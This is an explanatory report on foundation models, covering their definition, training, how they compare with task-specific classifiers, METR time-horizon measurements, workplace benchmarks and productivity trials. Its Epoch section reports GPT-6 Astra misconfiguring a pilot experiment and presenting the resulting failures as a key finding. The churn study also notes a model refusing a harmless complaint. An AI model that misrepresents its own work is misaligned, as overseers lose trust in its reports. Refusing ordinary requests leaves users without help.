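# Foundation models: what they add to human work, and the risks that ethical frameworks and laws must address

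## What is a foundation model, and how does it differ from a system built for one task?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are foundation models, and so are some models of images, speech and proteins. For most of the history of AI, developers instead picked one job, gathered data for it, and built a system that could do only that job. Such task-specific systems still filter spam and flag suspicious card payments.

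Either a foundation model or a system built for one task can sort customer complaints, which is a well-studied problem. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews years of work on the complaints that Americans file with their consumer finance regulator, in which some researchers sort the complaints by type and others predict whether the company will offer relief. Suppose a telephone company wants to file every incoming message under billing, faults or cancellation. It can have staff label a few thousand old messages by hand and train a classifier on them, which is a program that can only output one of those three categories. Or it can send each message to a foundation model with a prompt, a paragraph of instructions that names the categories. This requires no further training, and the company can add a fourth category later by editing the prompt.

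### The Stanford definition and the word "foundation"

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of over a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University. It refers to any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the training data itself. For example, the training program hides a word, the model predicts it, and the program checks the prediction against the hidden word. Adaptation is anything done afterwards to fit the model to a use, such as more training, written instructions or a connection to other software.

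Bommasani and Liang, who co-wrote the report, later explained the name in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. A foundation on its own is "fundamentally unfinished", they wrote, and somebody has to build on it before it is useful. They had considered "pretrained model", but it suggested that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining. They had also considered many invented terms, such as "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", and they chose among the candidates with a tournament. They did not mean "foundation" as praise, since foundations can be shaky.

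The description of foundation models as "unfinished" needs some updating. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that people should generally not use these models directly. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. But they use products built on top of the raw models, often by the same companies that trained them.

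The Stanford report describes the history of the field as the growth of emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a model gains an ability through training that nobody designed. Homogenization means that more and more applications use the same methods and, eventually, the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect all the applications built on it.

In the 1990s machine learning replaced hand-written rules with rules inferred from examples, and one algorithm could serve many applications. Experts still had to write code that turned raw text or pixels into something the algorithm could use. From about 2010 deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, automated this step too. Google released BERT, which learned by filling in missing words ("I like ___ sprouts" is the report's example), at the end of 2018. Before BERT, this kind of training was a specialty within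 language research. Afterwards most researchers in the field started from BERT or a related model, usually adding some training on labelled examples for their task.

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. It could take on a new task from a description in the prompt. Its developers had not specifically trained it to do this and did not expect it, and this ability remains the standard example of emergence.

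The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to the definition of emergence. His *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) uses the word only for a qualitative change that results from increasing a quantity, as when ice melts as it warms. Its example is arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 over a thirtyfold increase in model size. An ability that nobody designed may not be emergent in this sense, because it may grow smoothly from one model to the next, which gives people a fair chance of predicting it.

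### Related names

"Large language model" is a narrower term than "foundation model". It refers to models trained on large bodies of text, which Bommasani and Liang treat as one kind of foundation model among several. "Generative AI" refers to systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. BERT is a foundation model, but people mostly used it for search and classification rather than to generate text. A small network that draws only cartoon faces is generative AI but not a foundation model. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given date, so it can stop being one when better models appear.

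"General-purpose AI model" is the term in EU law, and it comes closest to "foundation model". The definition that accompanies the AI Act's *Recital 99* turns on what the model can do: it must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Self-supervised training is typical of such models but the definition does not require it, and it leaves out models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. Size alone does not settle the question either. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it. (The legal thresholds themselves are a separate matter.)

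The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. It is much less clear whether AlphaFold 3 performs enough distinct tasks to meet the EU's wording. The near-synonymous terms therefore cover GPT-3 and its successors, but may differ in whether they cover specialised scientific models.

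*Recital 97* of the EU's AI Act also calls for general-purpose models to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". The reason is easiest to see in how developers make these models.

### From raw data to a working product

Most companies publish little about their training runs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a mid-sized language model with 32 billion parameters.

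Pretraining came first and took most of the effort. The model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), predicting each from those before it. The team then trained it on collections of 100 billion tokens each that were richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards long documents. All this training took about 47 days and used 1,024 specialised chips for most of that time.

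Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a customer's complaint, it may well produce a second complaint. The next stage, post-training, took the Olmo team about nine days and had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample instructions. In preference tuning, it receives pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones; for mathematics and code, another program can often check whether an answer is right. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, not counting the research that led to the recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

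Then somebody has to turn the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. A system is an agent if its software lets the model work towards a goal by taking one action after another with tools such as a browser or a database. In the telephone company's case, a chatbot would answer the complaint, and an agent could also look up the account, find the double charge and issue the refund.

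The developer is the organization that trains the model, and the deployer is the organization that puts it to a particular use. They can be the same company, but one firm's customer service chatbot often runs on another firm's model.

BERT and GPT-3 went through only the first of these stages in a form close to today's. Current models follow instructions without elaborate prompting, and many accept images and sound as well as text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, code and science. Routine use of tools is newer still.

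### Why predicting text teaches other skills

It is not obvious that guessing the next word should prepare a model to sort complaints. The training procedure itself is simple. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −ln *p*(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

In the sentence "You charged me twice in March and I want a ___", the next word is "refund". If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5, it is about 0.7. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next token, repeating this trillions of times.

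Knowing English grammar, the tone of annoyed customers, and the fact that companies return money they took by mistake helps a model fill this blank. No one labels any of these. Training encodes them in the parameters because they lower the loss on this text and many others. A classifier with three categories needs to learn only what separates billing, faults, and cancellation in its few thousand examples, and a handful of words is often enough. Broad data also contain many tasks in the form of text to continue. The web has many letters with subject lines, questions with answers, and reviews with star ratings, so "Complaint: … Category: …" is a fairly ordinary text to complete.

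This explanation is plausible, but it is not a theory. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that standard learning theory could not fully explain why training on one objective helps so much with another. But there is direct evidence of the effect in a task very similar to the telephone company's.

Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, tested 25 systems on short chatbot messages, mostly about Swiss telephone companies. The systems had to decide whether a customer meant to leave a given company. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" shows an intent to leave Swisscom but not Salt, so the right answer depends on which company the system is asked about. On messages like this, two classifiers trained on the study's labelled data were right 51% and 60% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-6.2 Sol, a general model given only a prompt, was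 right 94% of the time. It had already learned how "from" and "to" work in a sentence before it was given this task.

### The two ways of sorting complaints compared

The same experiment illustrates the trade-offs across all 317 test cases. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the customers who want to leave and raises fewer false alarms.

| System | How it came to do the task | F1 | Cases it can decide alone at 95% accuracy | Time per message | Price per 1,000 |
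|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts + logistic regression | trained on labelled messages | 0.62 | 38% | 0.8 ms | none |
| Sentence embeddings + logistic regression | trained on labelled messages | 0.65 | 38% | 9 ms | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | prompt | 0.90 | 81% | 0.95 s | $0.058 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | prompt | 0.94 | 100% | 1.50 s | $0.684 |
| d1.2-ultra | typed question | 0.94 | 100% | 0.30 s | $0.009 |

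The last row covers typed decision models, a class of product that has existed only since September 2026. A typed decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of generating text. Several are general language models that their vendors retrained for this purpose, so they behave like classifiers whose categories the customer can rewrite.

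These figures make the general models look slightly better than they should, because the classifiers learned from only about 250 labelled cases at a time, and some of the large models may have seen the messages, which have been public since 2018, in pretraining. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that a small specialised model needed about 100 labelled examples, on average, to catch up with a prompted general one, though yes-or-no tasks could take thousands. The general models in that study are now old, but *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) also found specialised models ahead when classifying conflict events into nine categories. The weakest specially trained model reached 73% accuracy, while the best commercial model, working without examples, reached 66%.

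The broadest recent test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), had similar results. It took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, a typed decision model given only a written question. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46. On the 38 test sets where the original method had been trained on the paper's own labelled data, Jev matched or beat it on only 4.

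The reason they gave most often was that the human labellers followed a convention that the category's name does not reveal. The telephone company may have such conventions too. If staff have always filed a fault under "billing" once it led to a refund, a classifier learns this from the labels, whereas someone has to write it into the prompt. Such conventions are probably only part of the explanation, since adding sentences that state them raised the scores by only 2.5 points.

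In their study, retraining an open general model on 500 labels worked best, closing 97% of the gap to the published methods. Smaller pretrained models of the BERT family closed 59%. Both are foundation models by the Stanford definition, adapted to one task. A company that wants a purpose-built classifier today will therefore usually start from a foundation model too, and its choice is whether to deploy a narrow, fixed product or the general model itself.

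The two also differ in when the deployer pays. A classifier costs money at the start, for labels and training, and then almost nothing per message. With a prompted model, the deployer pays by use, because the developer has already paid the enormous initial cost and recovers it from all its customers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports running costs and delays for prompted models that are ten to a hundred times those of specially trained ones. The difference in dollars is often small, though. At the prices in the table, a million messages cost $684 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $9 with d1.2-ultra.

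Foundation models can take a much wider range of inputs than systems built for one task. A classifier trained on short English messages about telephone bills cannot sensibly classify a complaint in Portuguese, a photograph of a broken router, or a four-page letter that raises three problems at once. If it can process them at all, it will still assign each to one of its categories. Many general models can handle all three kinds of input, though the quality varies.

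Responsibility is simpler with the classifier, because the telephone company chose the data, trained and tested the model, and can freeze it or return to an earlier version. With a general model, the developer chooses the training data and decides how the model responds to instructions, usually without knowing that anyone will use it to sort complaints. The deployer chooses the categories, writes the prompt and decides what happens to customers whose messages are misclassified, but usually hasn't seen the training data. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a developer can also update the model behind the service, so that the same prompt gives different answers than before. A company can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, but it then has to handle the upkeep.

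The two kinds of system differ most in how thoroughly they can be tested. The classifier has only three possible outputs, so the company can test it on a few hundred new messages and get an accuracy figure that covers everything it does, as long as customers keep writing similar messages. The company can measure a general model's accuracy at sorting complaints in the same way, as Weisser and Lukassen did. Even in their test, a few answers fell outside the task, which cannot happen with a classifier. GPT-6.2 Sol refused to respond to "I hate swisscom, I quit", and a smaller model several times returned a long run of digits instead of a probability. Once the model talks to customers directly, they can ask it for legal advice, a poem or another customer's address, and the company cannot tell from the accuracy figure for sorting complaints how it will respond. No one, including the developer,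 can give the company a complete list of what else the model can do.

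## How wide a range of work can one model do?

Nobody can list everything a general model can do, so researchers estimate its range from samples of tasks. The simplest sample is an exam, such as MMLU, which was published in 2020 and covers subjects from genetics to international law. Timothy Lee (2026) tracks models' MMLU scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is about as high as a model can get by answering correctly, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

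Researchers then wrote harder exams, but scores on different exams can't be converted into one another in any obvious way, so it is hard to tell how much more a 2026 model can do than a 2020 model. These exams also leave out work that takes hours and needs tools, which is most of what people are paid to do.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of different tasks in the same unit: the time a human expert needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

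METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.

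The model then attempts each task six times as an agent, with tools and a limit on how much it can write. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, in the form that appears in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

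*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. For the 80% horizon, the bracket comes to 1/4, so the horizon is two hours if β is 1 and half an hour if β is 0.5. The 99% horizon is about five minutes if β is 1 and about three seconds if β is 0.5. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result substantially.

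An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with this horizon does not have an even chance on every eight-hour task. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a new hire or a contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often have been quicker.

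These are the approximate 50% horizons that Timothy Lee gives for well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks, found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. Recent growth has been faster. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in fourteen months, doubling about every three and a half months.

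These measurements cover software and related work, so they show depth in one area better than breadth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew roughly exponentially in those fields too, but their lengths varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models of the time were bad at seeing what was on the screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single time-horizon figure for a model applies to only one kind of work.

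### How reliable the horizons are

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate it on the curve, and it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. In May 2026, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

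Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical people. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

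Even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, ability may not grow in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. "Exponential" describes the growth in human hours, and it is less clear what it would mean for ability itself to grow exponentially.

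Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks, which is that they can usually be split up. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one fault, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a month of software work can be divided, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Even if it works only in part, a horizon of a year would mean something quite different from a horizon of an hour.

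### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, METR published a larger set of tasks, including some far longer than the old ones and some whose answers cannot be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The results on the second kind were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored the models' designs for a new AI evaluation and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

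Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps the best designs are now competent but not worth adopting. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

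This gap may exist because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it can for most code and much mathematics. No program can check a choice of research direction, and the right choice may take a year to become clear. A program could score all of METR's original tasks, so they came from the kind of work where reinforcement learning helps most.

### A model in an employee's job

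Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked each result by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

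In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Every task still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information.

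In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two in the title, and still none met the employee standard. Two of the six lead Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so leading on benchmarks was not enough to meet that standard.

Epoch's test is small and covers one unusual workplace. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task from it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the remaining list will always consist of things they can't do. Every model would then keep failing the test for a long time, even as models did a growing share of Epoch's work.

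A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, tests whether agents can complete a simulated nine-hour workday in which responsibilities change and the organisation's rules still apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other 16 models stayed below 20%. So the range of work AI can handle depends heavily on which model a company buys, probably more than a chart of the leading models suggests.

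### Do the measures conflict?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters use with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasters' figures are partly extrapolations, made by converting a model's score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, into an estimated METR horizon. For the same models at 80% success, Naam finds these estimates 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

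The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November report on how agents are changing its research. The report's best-known figure is much less bleak. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. Fitting METR's curve to that point and to 80% at 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. This is a crude calculation from two points, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen. When success falls slowly with task length, as it seems to here, a model's 80% horizon can be far shorter than its 50% horizon.

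Two hours is still far below what METR's tasks would suggest, given that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Part of the difference arises because a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and the history of the project, and so gets more done in two hours than a newcomer would. Another part arises because METR chose tasks that were self-contained and clearly specified. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole product instead of running automatic tests on it.

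Naam also responds to an objection about impossible tasks. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a hopeless idea work, whereas most of METR's tasks have a recorded human solution. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed at only 80%, and a single ordinary failure would put it below 80%. The 80% horizon would then reflect the requests more than the models. I do not know of a published count of such requests, which would settle the point.

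Most of the disagreement, then, arises because the figures measure different things. METR's horizon describes what a model can do when somebody has already turned the problem into a clean task, while the companies' figures include messier work. OpenAI's own statements differ in the same way. In September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 46% covers whatever researchers actually delegated, whether or not the tasks were well defined.

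Naam's criticism is strongest against forecasts that treat the first kind of horizon as the second. It is weaker as a criticism of METR's measurements, since METR itself warns against that reading. Naam's and METR's findings could conflict on one point, the speed of growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If messy work lagged behind clean work by a fixed amount, both horizons should grow at the same rate. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and impossible requests would also slow the measured growth.

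### Tests built from paid work

Other researchers ask which paid tasks a model can do. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, draws its tasks from occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy, and professionals compare the model's work with that of a person in the field. The Remote Labor Index, from the same year, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 kinds of work. In its first results, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Those results date from the generation of GPT-5, so they are useful as a baseline but don't describe current models.

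The two tests differ in how much of the job they give the model. GDPval provides a written assignment and the necessary files, so somebody has already decided what needs doing. A freelance project is closer to what a client would pay for, and a missing file or sloppy finish can make it fail. A job's price is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs presumably take people longer.

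Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that anyone tracking the best models should look where those models matter most. Their own test has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist suppliers, in 11 fields that include chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. Their approach is reasonable for deciding which expensive model to buy, but it measures breadth less well than choosing fields by GDP share, because a test can't show how far a model's abilities extend if its makers have removed the fields where they expect AI to have little impact.

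Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, a limit that capability tests don't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly finds from daily use that the model is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage shows on tasks that are difficult, complex or long. What people use models for is therefore poor evidence of what the models can do. Someone who only asks for recipes and polite emails will see hardly any difference between two models with very different time horizons.

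### Results in unlike fields

Individual achievements show a model's range better than an average does. By early 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and had ported a very large computer game to a new platform. Cotra estimates that such projects would take people weeks or months, and describes the results as imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. In the same year, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, which took six months according to Mantell and Stewart. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

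No developer built a separate system for each of these tasks. But the examples are the best results from several models, chosen because they are impressive. All of them can also be checked, since a compiler either works or doesn't, a game ends in a win or a loss, and physicists can verify a derivation. This fits the pattern in METR's update.

It does not fit everything, though. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable for the most impressive thing it could make for the readers of a newsletter, with no further guidance. Fable produced a video with a twist ending, which Mollick judged to be at the level of a human expert. No program can check whether a twist ending is clever. Mollick calls Fable "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing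 with people, and most whole jobs. Even within it, Mollick finds important gaps, which are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors.

Different models also have different weaknesses. Epoch computes its index separately for mathematics and software, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses it to compare two leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also weak at software engineering, though it came first overall on their test. The overall ranking can therefore mislead a company choosing a model for one job.

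### Where narrower systems still do better

The clearest direct comparisons are in text classification. Šuppa and Kopčan found that systems trained on a paper's own labels usually beat a prompted general model, partly because they had learned the labellers' conventions. The same advantage should exist wherever the right answer depends on records the general model has never seen, such as one hospital's admissions or one factory's sensor readings.

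Specialised systems also have an advantage where the data are not text. A language model learns about the weather from what people have written about it, while a forecasting model learns from decades of measurements. AlphaFold 3 likewise learned from the structures of molecules rather than descriptions of them. But an agent with access to such a system can run it, read the output and decide what to do next, as a scientist would. Any comparison between general and specialised models must therefore specify whether the general model may use tools. If it may, it is doing the job of the specialised system's operator rather than competing with the system, and the harder question is whether it notices when the output is wrong. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra failed to notice its own mistake.

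## How much better or faster do people work with these models?

Most people who use a foundation model at work give it only part of their job, such as writing a draft or a piece of code, then check the answer and do the rest themselves. Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with a model than without it. Uplift can be small even when the model is very capable, because writing instructions and checking answers take time.

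The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use the model, or for which tasks. If people choose for themselves, those who use the model may do better because they were already keener or more skilled.

### The first experiments

In one of the earliest trials, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) gave software developers a single task, which was to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 55.8% less time than those without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most software work is nothing like this task, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

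*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they needed by 40% and raised the quality of their texts by 18%, and the weaker writers gained most. People who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs two weeks later, and 1.6 times as likely after two months.

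Some studies report time saved and others report speed, so converting time saved to speed makes them easier to compare. If the time a task takes changes by a fraction *c*, the person works 1/(1 + *c*) times as fast. With 18% less time, for example, *c* is −0.18 and the person works 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as fast. The 40% saving in the writing experiment means working 1.67 times as fast, and the 55.8% saving in the web server task means working 2.26 times as fast.

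Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that a model can also make work worse. Consultants who used AI did better on some tasks but made more errors on one chosen to be beyond the model's ability. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that performance may decline when people use AI for work it cannot do. Today's models can do much more, but users still have to guess what a model can't do, and wrong answers are often as well written as right ones.

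### Customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents at work providing technical support to businesses. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14% on average. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Newer and less skilled agents improved substantially, while the most experienced hardly improved at all. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it.

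Ni and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in early 2024. The 5,940 agents in the trial handled returns, refunds and late deliveries by text chat, and all had been in the job for less than a year. About half of them got an assistant that identified the customer's likely problem and suggested a solution. They could send the suggested text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

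Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% sooner. But this step takes only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, and the whole chat became just 1.1% shorter. Agents may also have to contact the seller or get a solution approved, and suggested messages do little to speed that up. The effect was also small because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that chats would become 4.1% shorter for an agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat.

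Customers gave slightly better ratings, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But they came back with the same problem within three days just as often, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversations but not the solutions.

The agents with the best ratings before the trial saw their ratings fall, and more of their customers had to return. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because those who used it spent longer away from each chat. These were the best of a group of newcomers, though, so the trial did not test people with many years of experience.

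### Experienced developers who got slower

Some of the largest trials have been in software development. Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three of them, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave a random subset of the developers a tool that suggests how to complete their code. Developers who used it finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, so the tool probably helped, but the effect could be small or large. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it.

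Counting finished tasks can be misleading, because a developer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pieces. Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial that avoids this problem. In the first half of 2025, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each before a simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

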